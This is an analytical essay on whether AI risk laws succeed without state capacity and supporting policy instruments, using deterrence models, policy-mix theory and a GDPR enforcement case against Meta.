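# Whether AI Risk Laws Can Succeed Without State Capacity and Supporting Policy Instruments

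## What an AI law contains and what it leaves to others

An AI risk law is a binding rule meant to reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The harm may be a hiring program rejecting qualified applicants because of their race, or a developer losing control of an advanced model. The European Union's AI Act, which covers a wide range of such harms, entered into force in August 2024. In the United States, state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a guide for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI.

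An AI law typically defines who must obey it, sets out their duties, names an authority to enforce them and fixes a penalty. Passing the law does not by itself provide staff or tests. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) compares the policies of seven countries and the EU, and points out that a statute can create a duty but leave its operation to later rules. It adds that a government's ability to carry out its commitments depends on budgets and on the mandates of its institutions. When does an AI law need this kind of support, and when can it achieve its aim without it?

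A policy instrument is any tool a government uses to change behaviour, such as a legal duty, a tax, a subsidy, a purchasing rule, training or published information. Instruments that act on the same problem at the same time form a policy mix, even if nobody designed them together. Prabhakar and colleagues prefer the word "portfolio" and argue that its parts are not interchangeable. Voluntary guidance may explain a practice in more detail than any statute, but a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Instruments in a mix can also strengthen or weaken one another.

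### One duty and what it needs

Suppose a city requires every employer that screens job applicants by computer to test its system for bias and publish the result. New York City's law on hiring software is based on a similar duty. Five things must exist before this simple duty makes any applicant better off.

An AI law can leave to others the method for testing whether a program is fair. Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which are incompatible with one another. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B are qualified. A program that makes no errors selects exactly those 70 people. It passes a test that compares error rates but fails one that compares selection rates, because it selects 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

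Better software cannot remove the conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group's applicants who are qualified, *t* the share of the qualified whom the program selects, and *f* the share of the unqualified whom it selects. The group's selection rate is *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the two selection rates can match only when *t* = *f*, meaning the program selects unqualified people as readily as qualified ones. Two employers could therefore test identical programs and honestly publish opposite results. If the law doesn't specify which definition to use, the employer will choose one.

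The duty to test also requires people who can run the test. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a synthesis of empirical research on companies, describes gaps in expertise and uncertainty about how to turn broad principles into practice that both predate the surge in generative AI. It recommends that regulation help organisations build capacity as well as set rules for models and documents. But it also treats regulation as a signal that changes what companies spend effort on. A duty to test gives employers a reason to hire testers, so a law may create some of the support it needs.

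Next, the agency must know who is covered. Outsiders can see few signs that an employer screens applicants by computer. Curl and Rozenshtein note that officials can verify some facts fairly easily, such as whether a chip shipment crossed a border, but must rely on whistleblowers, audits or investigations to learn about a company's internal practices. Those methods cost more and catch less. If nobody keeps a list of the employers that use such software, the agency cannot tell whether an employer that files no report is breaking the law or has no software to test.

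When a report does arrive, the agency needs staff who can judge, for example, whether the sample was large enough and whether the tester picked a convenient definition of fairness. An agency without such staff can ask the industry for help, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), drawing on the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, warns that the expertise firms offer to regulators comes mixed with self-interest.

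Finally, the sanction must be credible. The expected penalty is the sanction for a violation multiplied by the chance that the agency detects and punishes it. Suppose the fine is $50,000 and only one in a hundred employers that ignore the duty pays it, so the expected penalty is $500. If the test costs $10,000, an employer that cares only about money will skip it. The city could raise the fine to $2 million, or keep the fine and catch and punish 40 offenders in every hundred. Either change would raise the expected penalty to $20,000.

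Larger penalties and more certain punishment are equivalent on paper, but Curl and Rozenshtein, citing the criminologist Daniel Nagin, argue that certainty deters far more than severity does. Nagin's evidence concerns crime, and the finding may not fully apply to companies, since one with a legal department may weigh the risk of punishment more calmly than a burglar would. To the extent that it does apply, legislatures have a problem, because they can raise a statutory penalty for free but must pay for inspectors to make punishment more certain.

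### Information, authority, money and organisation

The political scientist Christopher Hood proposed in 1983 that governments have only four basic resources for dealing with any problem, a scheme he later developed with Helen Margetts. *The Policy Instrument Approaches* (2017), a short guide from the International Public Policy Association, defines all four. Nodality is a position at the centre of social and information networks. Authority is the legal power to command or prohibit. Treasure is money or anything the government can exchange like money. Organisational capacity is a stock of people, skills, land, buildings and technology.

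The bias-testing duty and the fine that enforces it draw on authority. A recommended test method or a public register of employers' results draws on nodality, but a method that the city makes compulsory also draws on authority. Funding for a testing laboratory or for the agency itself is treasure. Agency staffing is organisation, and it requires treasure every year.

Training fits more than one category in the scheme. The city uses its organisation, and adds to it, when an agency's own statisticians teach its inspectors. It spends treasure when it pays a university to train independent auditors, and it relies on nodality when it posts free instructions for employers.

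Procurement rules, which govern what the state buys and from whom, combine treasure with authority. A city can refuse to buy screening software that nobody has tested for bias. A vendor without a test loses the sale, so the city doesn't need an inspector to find offenders or a fine to punish them. The rule binds only vendors that want the city's business, but Curl and Rozenshtein observe that companies compete on the measures government buyers set, which can shift a whole market.

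A statute reliably supplies only one of the four resources, authority. In an interview for *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a member of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council made this point about the state's AI plan: "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates."

### State capacity

Hood's scheme, as IPPA notes, treats government as a black box. It lists the resources a government has but doesn't cover how well the people inside use them. Two agencies with the same powers, budget and number of staff can perform very differently, and this is usually called a difference in capacity.

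State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided, which depends on money, skilled staff, information, organisation and political backing. Scholars have not settled on one vocabulary. *Mapping scientific research on policy capacity*, a review of the literature, found them writing of state, administrative, governance and bureaucratic capacity for overlapping ideas, with diverging definitions. The most useful framework for taking the idea apart comes from Xun Wu, M. Ramesh and Michael Howlett, who in 2015 distinguished three kinds of skill. Analytical skills produce and interpret evidence, operational skills turn decisions into organised work, and political skills win and keep support. Each exists at the level of the individual official, the organisation and the wider system, which gives nine cells. For the bias-testing duty they might look like this:

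| | Analytical | Operational | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | A statistician who can tell a sound bias test from a poor one | An inspector who can take a case from complaint to fine | An official who can foresee which employers will resist, and why |
| Organisation | Records that link each employer to its published tests | A steady budget and a clear division of work | An agency head who has the mayor's backing |
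| System | Universities that train auditors, and bodies that write test standards | Courts that hear appeals promptly, and agencies that share cases | Public trust in the agency and acceptance of the law |

Strength in one cell does not make up for a gap in another. An agency with many statisticians will achieve little if the mayor does not want to confront employers. Money fills some cells within months but does little to fill others, such as public trust.

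Regulatory capacity is the part of state capacity that an enforcing agency needs to write guidance, detect violations, judge technical evidence and impose sanctions. It is distinct from the legal powers the agency holds. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) coded 409 laws and policies on false and harmful online information and scored the powers they confer. The correlation between that score and a World Bank measure of government effectiveness was about −0.03, or almost no linear relationship, so the powers written into a law are a poor guide to how effective the government behind it is. The dataset has no consistent record of staff, funding or caseloads, so it can't show which governments enforced their laws better.

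### Three meanings of success

People who disagree about whether a law "worked" often mean different things by the word. *Evaluating Environmental Policies* (Bennear and Coglianese, 2004) describes a chain in which officials adopt and implement a policy, businesses or individuals change their behaviour, and conditions in the world then improve. Once a law is adopted, success can therefore mean that officials apply it, that those it regulates comply with it, or that the harm falls.

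Officials may barely enforce a law. Abbas and colleagues report about 16 arrests in 793 recorded cases of deepfake sexual offences in South Korea over three years. In the first nine months of 2024, police received 812 reports and apprehended 387 suspects, having set up a dedicated task force that year. The comparison is rough because an apprehension may not amount to an arrest. The legislature widened the offence only in September 2024, so that change cannot explain a rise that mostly came earlier. Abbas and colleagues suspect that limited capacity had held back enforcement of the older law, though greater public attention, more reporting and changes in offending could also have contributed to the rise.

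Companies may break a law even when officials apply it. In December 2023, the European Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Two years later it fined the company €120 million for deceptive verification practices and for failings in its advertising records and researchers' access to data. X has challenged the decision, but if the Commission is right, a very large company broke the law while it was in force.

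Compliance with a law may not reduce the harm it targets. In 2010 the US Congress tried to cut the income that armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo earn from minerals by having the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) require companies to report where their tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold come from. Companies file the reports, but *Conflict Minerals* (2024), an evaluation by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in the country's east. It found that the rule was associated with the spread of violence around informal gold mines, perhaps because gold is easier to smuggle than the other three minerals. Among companies that investigated their supply chains in depth in 2023, an estimated 62% could not determine the source of their minerals. The SEC disputed some of the findings and methods, and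 GAO made adjustments that did not materially change its results. Regulatory capacity does little to fix this kind of failure, since more accountants at the SEC would not have made gold harder to smuggle.

The bias-testing duty has the same weakness. It only requires an employer to test the program and publish the results, so an employer can publish results that show serious bias and keep using the program. The employer can also drop the program and return to human recruiters, who have biases of their own.

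Conversely, harm may fall for reasons unrelated to the law. Bennear and Coglianese describe economist Michael Greenstone's study of US counties that came under stricter rules on sulphur dioxide, an air pollutant. Concentrations fell faster in those counties than elsewhere, but after Greenstone controlled for other causes, the stricter rules accounted for only a small decrease, generally too small to distinguish from chance. Success in the third and most demanding sense therefore means that harm falls because of the law.

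### Two theses about support

With these terms, it is possible to state two rival claims.

> *Strong thesis*: No AI risk law succeeds unless the state adds capacity and other policy instruments to it.

> *Conditional thesis*: An AI risk law's need for added capacity and other instruments depends on how much work the law gives the state.

Views close to the strong thesis are common in writing about AI policy. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the success of the EU AI Act's enforcement system "ultimately depends on the institutional capacity" of the authorities that run it. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, expects effective regulation to depend less on one exhaustive statute than on linked instruments such as evaluation standards and reporting duties, though his argument is conceptual and offers no new data. Curl and Rozenshtein argue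 that a rule nobody can enforce may be worse than no rule, because it creates an illusion of oversight and burdens only the companies that obey it.

The argument that an AI law's success depends on state capacity begins with what regulators have to know. *Law Proofing the Future* quotes Maureen Ohlhausen, a former commissioner of the US Federal Trade Commission, who observed that regulators need more detailed knowledge when rules are more prescriptive and industries are more complex. Officials need to understand model-building to enforce a rule about how engineers must build a model, while a rule that a company must publish its safety plan requires, at a minimum, someone to check that the plan is there. The number of companies also matters, since a handful of large developers is easier to watch than thousands of employers.

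Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council and read 49 policy documents from 19 states. North Carolina was already required to list its own AI systems, but AI-specific ways for residents to challenge a decision were still only recommendations. They argue this is partly because an inventory fits an existing office and its reporting routine, whereas a complaint process with real authority needs new staff and legal standing. But the governor could order inventories without the legislature, while enforceable rights required its approval, so the difference does not show that capacity was the cause.

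A legislature can also reduce an agency's work by letting people sue when an AI system harms them. The burden then falls on courts and victims, and Curl and Rozenshtein point out that people who cannot afford a lawyer may get little from such a regime. A defender of the strong thesis could fairly reply that the need for capacity has only moved. This reply is strong where the courts need new expertise or the victims need legal aid, but much weaker where existing courts can handle the claims, because the thesis concerns capacity that the state must *add*.

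Both theses are easy to protect from evidence. Anyone who infers capacity from success makes the strong thesis true by definition, so a fair test must measure staff, budgets and expertise separately from results. One law that reduced harm without extra resources or companion measures would then refute the strong thesis. The conditional thesis would survive that case, but it would be weakened if laws that require constant expert judgement worked as well under a poorly staffed office as under a well-staffed one. Neither thesis implies that resources are enough, so a well-funded law that fails is evidence against a different claim, that capacity guarantees success.

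Nine cases can test these claims. Six come from AI governance in New York City, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, where most of the rules are too new to have a long record of outcomes. The other three come from data protection, pollution control and climate policy, where governments have enforced rules for longer.

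## How policy instruments strengthen or weaken each other

Whether an AI law needs supporting instruments depends partly on how they would interact with it. Economists and political scientists have studied such interactions since the 1950s, mostly in economic and environmental policy. They still disagree on many points, including whether a government should build capacity before passing a law or pass the law first and let capacity develop afterward.

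### As many instruments as targets

In 1952 the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen proposed that a government needs as many independent instruments as it has targets. Suppose the city that requires employers to test their hiring software for bias wants to raise the share of employers that test by 40 percentage points and the share of tests that are sound by 10. Each extra $10,000 on the fine raises the share of employers that test by 10 points but lowers the share of sound tests by 5, because reluctant employers buy the cheapest test they can find. An extra $40,000 would persuade enough employers to test but lower the share of sound tests by 20 points, so no fine can hit both targets. If the city also trains auditors, and each course raises the share of sound tests by 5 points without changing how many employers test, then the extra $40,000 and six courses would hit both targets.

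"Independent" means that the instruments do not change the targets in the same proportions. A tax on employers that fail to test would probably not be independent of the fine, because it would push the same employers towards the same cheap tests. Suppose one unit of the first instrument changes the two targets by *a* and *c*, and one unit of the second changes them by *b* and *d*. The government can reach any combination of targets only if *ad* − *bc* is not zero. It is 10 × 5 − 0 × (−5) = 50 for the fine and the courses, and zero for the fine and a tax with identical effects.

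*Patching vs Packaging in Policy Formulation* (Howlett and Rayner, 2013) points out that Tinbergen was more careful than the policy designers who often simplify his rule to "one tool per goal". He justified the rule by the information and administrative costs of redundant tools, but he expected complicated policies to mix instruments and saw no guarantee that there would be as many instruments as targets. The arithmetic above also assumes that a course has the same effect whatever the fine. That assumption is wrong if employers have no reason to hire a trained auditor until they fear a fine, and counting instruments will not reveal the mistake.

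### A test for complementarity

Two instruments are complementary if their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. Write E(A) for the outcome with instrument A alone, E(B) for the outcome with B alone, and so on. A and B are complementary when

E(A and B) − E(A) − E(B) + E(neither) > 0.

The last term is there because E(A) and E(B) both include whatever would have happened anyway. Subtracting them removes that starting level twice, so the formula adds it back once. Here are invented figures for the number of employers, out of 1,000, that run a sound bias test:

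| | No training for auditors | Training for auditors |
|---|---|---|
| No law | 100 | 150 |
| Law | 300 | 500 |

The law alone adds 200 employers and training alone adds 50, but together they add 400. The two are complementary because their combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects by 150, which is the result the formula gives (500 − 300 − 150 + 100 = 150).

If the law and training together had produced 320 sound tests, the result would be −30. The city would still do better with both than with the law alone. The negative result would mean only that the instruments overlap, perhaps because the employers that respond to training are mostly those that would have obeyed the law anyway. Training would undermine the law only if the two together produced fewer than 300 sound tests.

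Support can make a law more effective without being necessary for it to succeed. In the table, training makes the law much more effective, yet the law on its own triples the number of sound tests. Supporters of the strong thesis, that no AI risk law succeeds without added support, have to show that the law alone fails, not just that support helps.

The test is hard to apply to real laws because it requires an estimate for all four situations. If a government passes a law and funds training in the same year, researchers can observe only "neither" and "both". Climate policy offers more variation, since many countries have adopted similar measures in different combinations. The result can also depend on whether effects are measured as differences or as ratios. If the joint figure were 400, the instruments would be complementary in the number of employers, because 400 − 300 − 150 + 100 = 50.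 They would fall short in ratios, because the law alone triples the number and training alone multiplies it by 1.5, which together would imply 450.

### Smart regulation

In their 1998 book *Smart Regulation*, Neil Gunningham, Peter Grabosky and Darren Sinclair tried to work out which environmental policy instruments strengthen one another. They started from the weaknesses of single instruments. Direct rules are dependable when enforced, but often inflexible. Taxes are efficient but usually less dependable, while information and voluntary schemes cost little but achieve little on their own. *Designing Smart Regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair's abridged version of the book's final chapter, concludes that a mix of instruments is better in most cases, though a ban alone may be enough for a highly toxic substance. It sorts combinations into those that are inherently complementary, those that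 are inherently counterproductive and those whose effect depends on the context.

Their main example of an inherently complementary pair is a performance standard with a voluntary scheme on top. A performance standard sets a required result, such as a maximum level of emissions, and lets the company choose how to achieve it. Under its 33/50 programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency encouraged companies to cut toxic releases below what the law required, while the legal limits still applied to companies that didn't join.

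A voluntary scheme and a mandatory standard do not inherently strengthen each other. Gunningham and Sinclair say that the voluntary scheme must aim higher than the standard, since two instruments aimed at the same level at best duplicate each other. They also expect little from pairing a voluntary scheme with a technology standard, which prescribes a particular device and leaves companies almost nothing to volunteer. Howlett and Rayner, describing work by Grabosky and others, even cite direct regulation and voluntary compliance as tools that counteract each other. The two can work either way, depending on what each requires and of whom. *Going Beyond Instrument Interactions* (Rogge and Reichardt, 2015) similarly reports growing evidence from innovation research that an instrument's design features, such as its stringency and predictability, may matter more than its type.

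The standard example of a counterproductive pair is a prescriptive rule added to a market instrument. Suppose two factories must together cut 100 tonnes of pollution, and one can do so for €20 a tonne while the other must pay €100. If the government issues tradable permits, the factory with low costs makes the whole cut for €2,000 and sells its spare permits to the other. If the government then orders each factory to cut at least 50 tonnes, the cost rises to €6,000 and total pollution stays the same. Gunningham and Sinclair accept this extra cost where pollution does local damage, as when farm chemicals run into a river, because people downstream gain nothing from a cut made elsewhere. Under a tax without a fixed cap, the extra rule might also reduce pollution further, so "counterproductive" here can mean that a policy costs more than it should even while the harm falls.

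Other combinations fail because the government pursues incompatible goals. Australia asked industry to cut greenhouse gas emissions voluntarily while its tax system subsidised diesel fuel. Gunningham and Sinclair propose removing the subsidy.

Gunningham and Sinclair favour mixes of instruments but warn against using every instrument at once, which they call "smorgasbordism". Companies can absorb only so many requirements, public money is limited, and some instruments will conflict. *Regulatory pluralism* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 1999) adds that introducing a new instrument to an existing mix can make matters worse. For example, a city that responds to weak compliance by adding a register, a certificate, a training course and a second audit may occupy the staff who could have enforced the original duty.

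### The enforcement pyramid

Regulators can save staff time by trying persuasion first. The criminologist John Braithwaite described enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the broad base. If a company does not respond, officials send a warning letter, then issue an administrative notice, then seek civil and criminal penalties, and finally suspend or revoke its licence. Most cases end near the base because companies know that regulators can impose the harsher penalties.

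In their 2017 chapter *Smart regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair give this pyramid three sides: one for the state, one for industry self-regulation, and one for outsiders such as banks, insurers, customers and campaign groups. Pressure can escalate on each side or move from one side to another. After the near meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which relied on education, peer pressure and shaming. Some plants still ignored it, and after five years of frustration the institute turned to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. The institute did most of the daily work, but its success depended on a state agency with the power and the will to act.

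Gradual escalation is the wrong approach in two situations. The first is when there is a serious risk of irreversible or catastrophic damage, because the harm may occur before the regulator has found out how much pressure is needed. In that case, Gunningham and Sinclair suggest imposing several instruments at once, with a regulatory safety net underneath. The second is when contact is so rare that the regulator gets only one chance to influence a company, as with small employers that inspectors almost never visit, because starting with a mild response makes sense only if the inspector will return.

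Both exceptions matter for AI. A law against losing control of an advanced model addresses damage that may be irreversible, and a city with thousands of employers may inspect each of them once, if at all. In both cases the regulator cannot rely on the mild early steps of the pyramid and must be ready to respond strongly from the start, which takes more expertise and preparation than sending a warning letter.

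Governments have adopted the phrase "smart regulation" more readily than the method. Gunningham and Sinclair complain that officials avoid climbing the pyramid for fear of offending business, avoid campaign groups for fear of losing control, and choose instruments as if from a "grab bag". Academic critics add that the theory neglects the institutions that have to carry it out. The 1998 chapter does set aside how well agencies enforce each instrument. Its advice on combining instruments therefore applies to those in use, and an unenforced rule may not strengthen the others.

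### Consistency and coherence

Political scientists have tried to describe a good policy mix in more general terms, but they use the same words for different things.

| Term | Howlett and Rayner | Rogge and Reichardt |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Tools reinforce one another | Goals, plans and tools at least do not conflict, and at best support one another |
| Coherence | Goals can coexist | Officials make and carry out policy in a coordinated way |
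| Congruence | Goals and tools work in the same direction | No separate term; part of consistency |

Rogge and Reichardt call policy instruments weakly consistent if they do not affect one another and strongly consistent if they reinforce one another. In the complementarity test, weak consistency gives a result of zero and strong consistency gives a positive result. A negative result can mean that the instruments are inconsistent, because they work against each other, or merely that they overlap.

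The right repair depends on which kind of coherence is missing. If a city wants employers to disclose how their hiring software works but has promised the vendors secrecy, its goals conflict, and only politicians can choose between them. If the city's labour office and technology office each hold half of the records on employers, the goals may be fine, but the offices need to share their files. Rogge and Reichardt describe a similar problem in Germany, where rivalry between the environment and economics ministries may have slowed the shift to renewable energy. They regard the single energy and climate departments in Britain and Denmark as a promising solution.

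Howlett and Rayner explain that policy mixes usually grow by layering, in which legislators add new instruments but keep the old ones because each has beneficiaries who defend it. The resulting goals and tools usually fit together badly. Since replacing the whole mix is rarely possible, they recommend deliberate "patching", in the way a software company repairs a program already in use. Drafters of AI laws will mostly be patching too, because the fields they regulate already have rules on discrimination, personal data and product safety.

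A policy mix must also be credible, which Rogge and Reichardt define as believable and reliable. For a company deciding whether to obey an AI law, credibility depends heavily on what happens to companies that break it.

### What a fine is worth to a company

Suppose a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of 3%, or €300 million, and can comply for €20 million. If it cares only about money and expects the maximum, its choice depends on the chance of a sanction:

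| Chance of sanction | Expected penalty | Cost of compliance | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | €6 million | €20 million | Break the law |
| 10% | €30 million | €20 million | Comply |

The company is indifferent between complying and not complying when the chance of a sanction is 20/300, or about 6.7%. Real fines are often below the maximum. If the regulator usually imposes a fifth of the maximum, or €60 million, the chance of a sanction has to reach one in three.

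Deterrence also depends on how accurately the regulator imposes fines. Let *p* be the chance that it fines a company that breaks the law, *q* the chance that it wrongly fines one that complies, and *F* the fine. Complying reduces a company's expected fines by (*p* − *q*)*F*. If *F* is €300 million and *p* is 10%, that reduction is €30 million when the regulator never fines compliant companies, but only €18 million when *q* is 4%. A company that must spend €20 million to comply would then save money by breaking the law. An agency that cannot judge technical evidence can therefore weaken deterrence even if it imposes many fines.

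This model leaves out much of what influences companies, including reputation and litigation. If a violation also has a 3% chance of leading to a scandal or lawsuit that costs €500 million, the expected cost of breaking the law rises by €15 million, from €6 million to €21 million, even when the regulator catches only 2% of offenders. Outsiders can apply this pressure only if they learn of the violation, and a law can help them do so. When the US government made companies publish their toxic releases, investors took the figures into account when pricing shares, according to Gunningham and Sinclair.

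Professional norms can also lead engineers to test a system, whatever the fine, because they think competent engineers do so. Heavy-handed enforcement can weaken this motive. Gunningham and Sinclair warn that people generally respond less well when compelled than when they volunteer, and that coercion can breed resentment. Companies may also never compare the cost of complying with the cost of a fine. They often pass up energy-saving investments that would pay for themselves, especially where energy is a small part of their costs, because managers are focused on other things. A company may break an AI law for the same reason, even if complying would be cheaper. Clear guidance could then do more good than a larger fine.

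Some companies comply before anyone checks, which can raise the others' chance of being fined. Suppose there are 100 companies like the one above and a regulator that can investigate five a year and always catches a violation when it investigates. If nobody complies, each company faces a 5% chance of a €300 million fine. The expected fine is €15 million, which is less than the cost of complying, so nobody has a reason to start. If 80 comply and the regulator can see which ones, it can spend its five investigations on the other 20. Their chance of a fine rises to 25% and their expected fine to €75 million, so they comply too. Complying becomes less expensive than violating once more than 25 companies comply voluntarily. The same five investigations can therefore sustain either widespread violation or widespread compliance, depending on how many companies comply at the start and whether the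 regulator can tell which ones have.

Legislators can also choose a duty that is easier to check. Gunningham and Sinclair describe Ronald Mitchell's research on oil tankers, whose crews discharged oil at sea. An international treaty that relied on states to punish deliberate spills failed almost completely, partly because nobody could watch the whole ocean and partly because some states lacked the resources or the will to enforce it. A later regime required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water and was extremely successful, even though the equipment cost more. Shipowners could not operate without builders, insurers and the societies that certify ships, none of which had an interest in letting them evade the rule. States still had to act, but they no longer had to catch ships discharging oil in mid-ocean. The case supports the conditional thesis, that a law's need for added support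 depends on how much work it gives the state.

### Whether capacity or the law should come first

If a law needs capacity the state lacks, the government can build the capacity first or pass the law and hope that capacity follows. The best-known warning against passing the law first comes from development economics. *Building State Capability* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2017) uses the term "premature load bearing" for giving an organisation tasks it cannot yet perform, and compares this to driving heavy traffic across a paper bridge. The organisation fails at the task and may lose the ability it had.

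The more demanding a rule is, the more people gain by evading it, and the harder they press officials for exceptions. Once exceptions become normal, changing the written law no longer changes what officials do. Customs data from Kenya and Pakistan fit the first part of this account. As official tariff rates rose, so did the share of import value that officials collected, but only until the official rate reached about 60%. Building permits are a second example. Companies report waiting an average of 47 days for a permit in countries where the legal procedure takes more than 300 days, and 58 days in countries where it takes fewer than 200.

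*The 'big stuck' in state capability and premature load bearing* (Pritchett, 2019) describes later work that took state capability into account. Among countries scoring 2 or less on a ten-point capability scale, a legal procedure that was 100 days longer was associated with a larger share of companies getting their permit in about two weeks, almost certainly too fast to be legal. Stricter rules were associated with less compliance in all countries scoring below 4. In Sudan, the legal procedure took 270 days, but 101 of 108 companies reported getting a permit in under 15 days.

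These figures show that strict law and lax practice can coexist. They are weaker evidence that strictness *causes* the laxity, since politicians who sell exemptions have a motive to write strict rules. The tariff figures show collection levelling off, not collapsing as the bridge metaphor suggests. The permit result comes from states with very low capability, so it doesn't automatically apply to the European Union or New York. The mechanism might still operate in a rich country if a new office had to confront powerful companies before it had its own staff or routines.

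Governments with well-established agencies may also struggle to implement new laws, because governments tend to add policies faster than they remove them, a pattern called policy accumulation. Christian Adam, Steffen Hurka, Christoph Knill and Yves Steinebach found that the average number of environmental measures in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies, quadrupled between the 1980s and the 2010s (cited in Fernández-i-Marín, Knill et al., 2024, *Bureaucratic Quality and the Gap between Implementation Burden and Administrative Capacities*). The number of social measures doubled, while administrative capacity largely stagnated.

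Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025), in the *Conclusion* to their book on overloaded agencies, report a similar pattern in six countries. The average stock of environmental policies there grew by 662% between 1976 and 2020, while administrative resources at best stood still. Yet they see no widespread failure of government, because agencies cope through triage, putting some tasks first and delaying or abandoning others. The number of policies is also only a rough measure of workload, since banning one chemical takes far less work than running a permit system for every factory. Assigning an AI law to an existing agency therefore risks overloading it, but the agency would probably neglect only some of its tasks, which may or may not include its AI duties.

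The argument for passing the law first is mainly political. A law gives an agency a mandate, and with it a reason to ask for money. It also creates demand for skills, as the bias-testing duty does for testers. Waiting lets opponents block the law by saying that the agency is not ready, and they can help keep it unready by voting against its budget. If the law has to wait for capacity, that capacity may never be built. Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues argue that politicians gain more from adopting policies than from funding the staff to carry them out, because voters can rarely tell whom to thank for a better-run agency.

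However, the same incentive also counts against the case for passing laws first. A mandate entitles an agency to ask for money but does not oblige anyone to provide it, and politicians who have already taken credit for a new law have little reason to fund its enforcement. The record of policy accumulation suggests that they often don't. Britain's Environment Agency, for example, received new responsibilities while its budget shrank substantially.

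Knill and colleagues note that a rule, once in place, creates groups with an interest in keeping it, which makes it hard for governments to repeal. But people can defend a law's text without defending its enforcement. Pritchett argues that strict, unenforced rules survive this way because campaigners who won the law do not want it relaxed, companies find a private deal easier than lobbying for a better rule, and politicians enjoy deciding who gets an exemption. The law is therefore safe from repeal, but nobody with influence presses for inspectors to enforce it.

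Governments more reliably build the capacity to carry out new laws where policymakers are also accountable for implementation. Procedures at Denmark's environmental agency require policymakers to assess whether a new rule is feasible before adopting it, and Germany's federal employment agency negotiates with the government over what new programmes will need. Scandinavian governments usually match new policies with the ability to carry them out, according to the European Research Council's *When policies pile up*. Across 21 OECD countries between 1976 and 2018, Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues found a smaller gap between policies and capacity where policymaking and implementation were more closely linked. These countries may differ in other ways that also help, but the pattern is evidence that new laws don't always have to exceed the state's capacity to implement them.

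A legislature can also pass a law at once but delay its heaviest duties. Gunningham and Sinclair compare three arrangements that began with voluntary action by industry. The United States left the threat of binding climate targets implicit. New Zealand announced that it would introduce a carbon tax if industry missed its targets, but a later government could drop the plan. Australia legislated a quota scheme that would start automatically if industry failed to reduce certain chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Opponents would have had to repeal the Australian provision, which is harder than asking for a delay. An AI law could use the same device by setting a fixed date for each duty and funding the agency beforehand. A fixed date alone would not give the agency more staff, so this addresses the fear of a veto better than the fear of overload.

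A law's need for another instrument may also be temporary. South Australia banned the clearing of native vegetation on farmland, but the ban was largely unenforceable while farmers believed they had a right to clear their land. The state paid compensation to those it refused a permit until opposition had mostly faded, then stopped paying and kept the ban.

The law-first side predicts that the enforcing agency's staff and budget will grow in the years after a law passes, while the capacity-first side predicts that exceptions and unexamined violations will multiply wherever the duties exceed what the staff can handle. If companies obeyed the law while the agency stayed small, neither prediction would hold, and the reason would probably be the duty itself or people outside the state who can enforce it.

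## Data protection: a strong European law with uneven enforcement

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, has applied since 25 May 2018. Companies and public bodies need a legal ground, such as consent, to use information about people, and people can ask to see, correct or delete what an organisation holds on them. Like many AI laws, the GDPR covers a very large number of organisations whose breaches are hard to see from outside. Unlike most laws, it also requires each member state, under Article 52, to give its data protection authority the staff, money and equipment to enforce it.

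### How a cross-border case works

Every EU country has an authority that handles complaints and can investigate on its own initiative. It can issue reprimands, order a company to change or stop what it does with data, and impose fines. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to a summary by noyb, a campaign group in Vienna.

If a company's use of data affects people in several countries, the authority in the country where the company has its main EU base leads the case. For Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft that is Ireland, and for Amazon it is Luxembourg. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead rejects their objections, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit. The Board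 normally has one month, or two in complex cases, to issue a binding decision, and the lead must base its final decision on it. An authority that cannot wait for this process may act on its own territory for up to three months and ask the Board for an urgent decision, due within two weeks (EDPB, 2026).

The GDPR therefore set deadlines for most of what happens after the draft, but none for the draft itself.

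### A complaint about Facebook's advertising

Shortly before the GDPR took effect, Facebook's owner, Meta, rewrote its terms of service to make personalised advertising part of its contract with each user. Meta argued that it therefore didn't need separate consent. On the first day of the new law, noyb, chaired by the lawyer Max Schrems, complained to the Austrian authority that this was a way around the consent rules, and the case went to Ireland.

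| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2018 | noyb files the complaint |
| October 2021 | The Irish authority circulates a draft that accepts Meta's contract argument and proposes a fine of €28–36 million for unclear information |
| 5 December 2022 | The Board rejects the contract argument and tells Ireland to raise the fine |
| 31 December 2022 | The Irish authority fines Meta €210 million and gives it three months to comply |
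| October 2023 | After Norway imposes a temporary ban, the Board instructs Ireland to stop Meta from relying on either the contract or its "legitimate interest" |
| November 2023 | Meta starts asking European users to consent to personalised advertising or pay for a version without it |

The final decision took 55 months, and 40 of those passed before the other authorities saw a draft. Between that draft and the final decision, the fine grew roughly six- or sevenfold. A parallel case about Instagram led to a further fine of €180 million.

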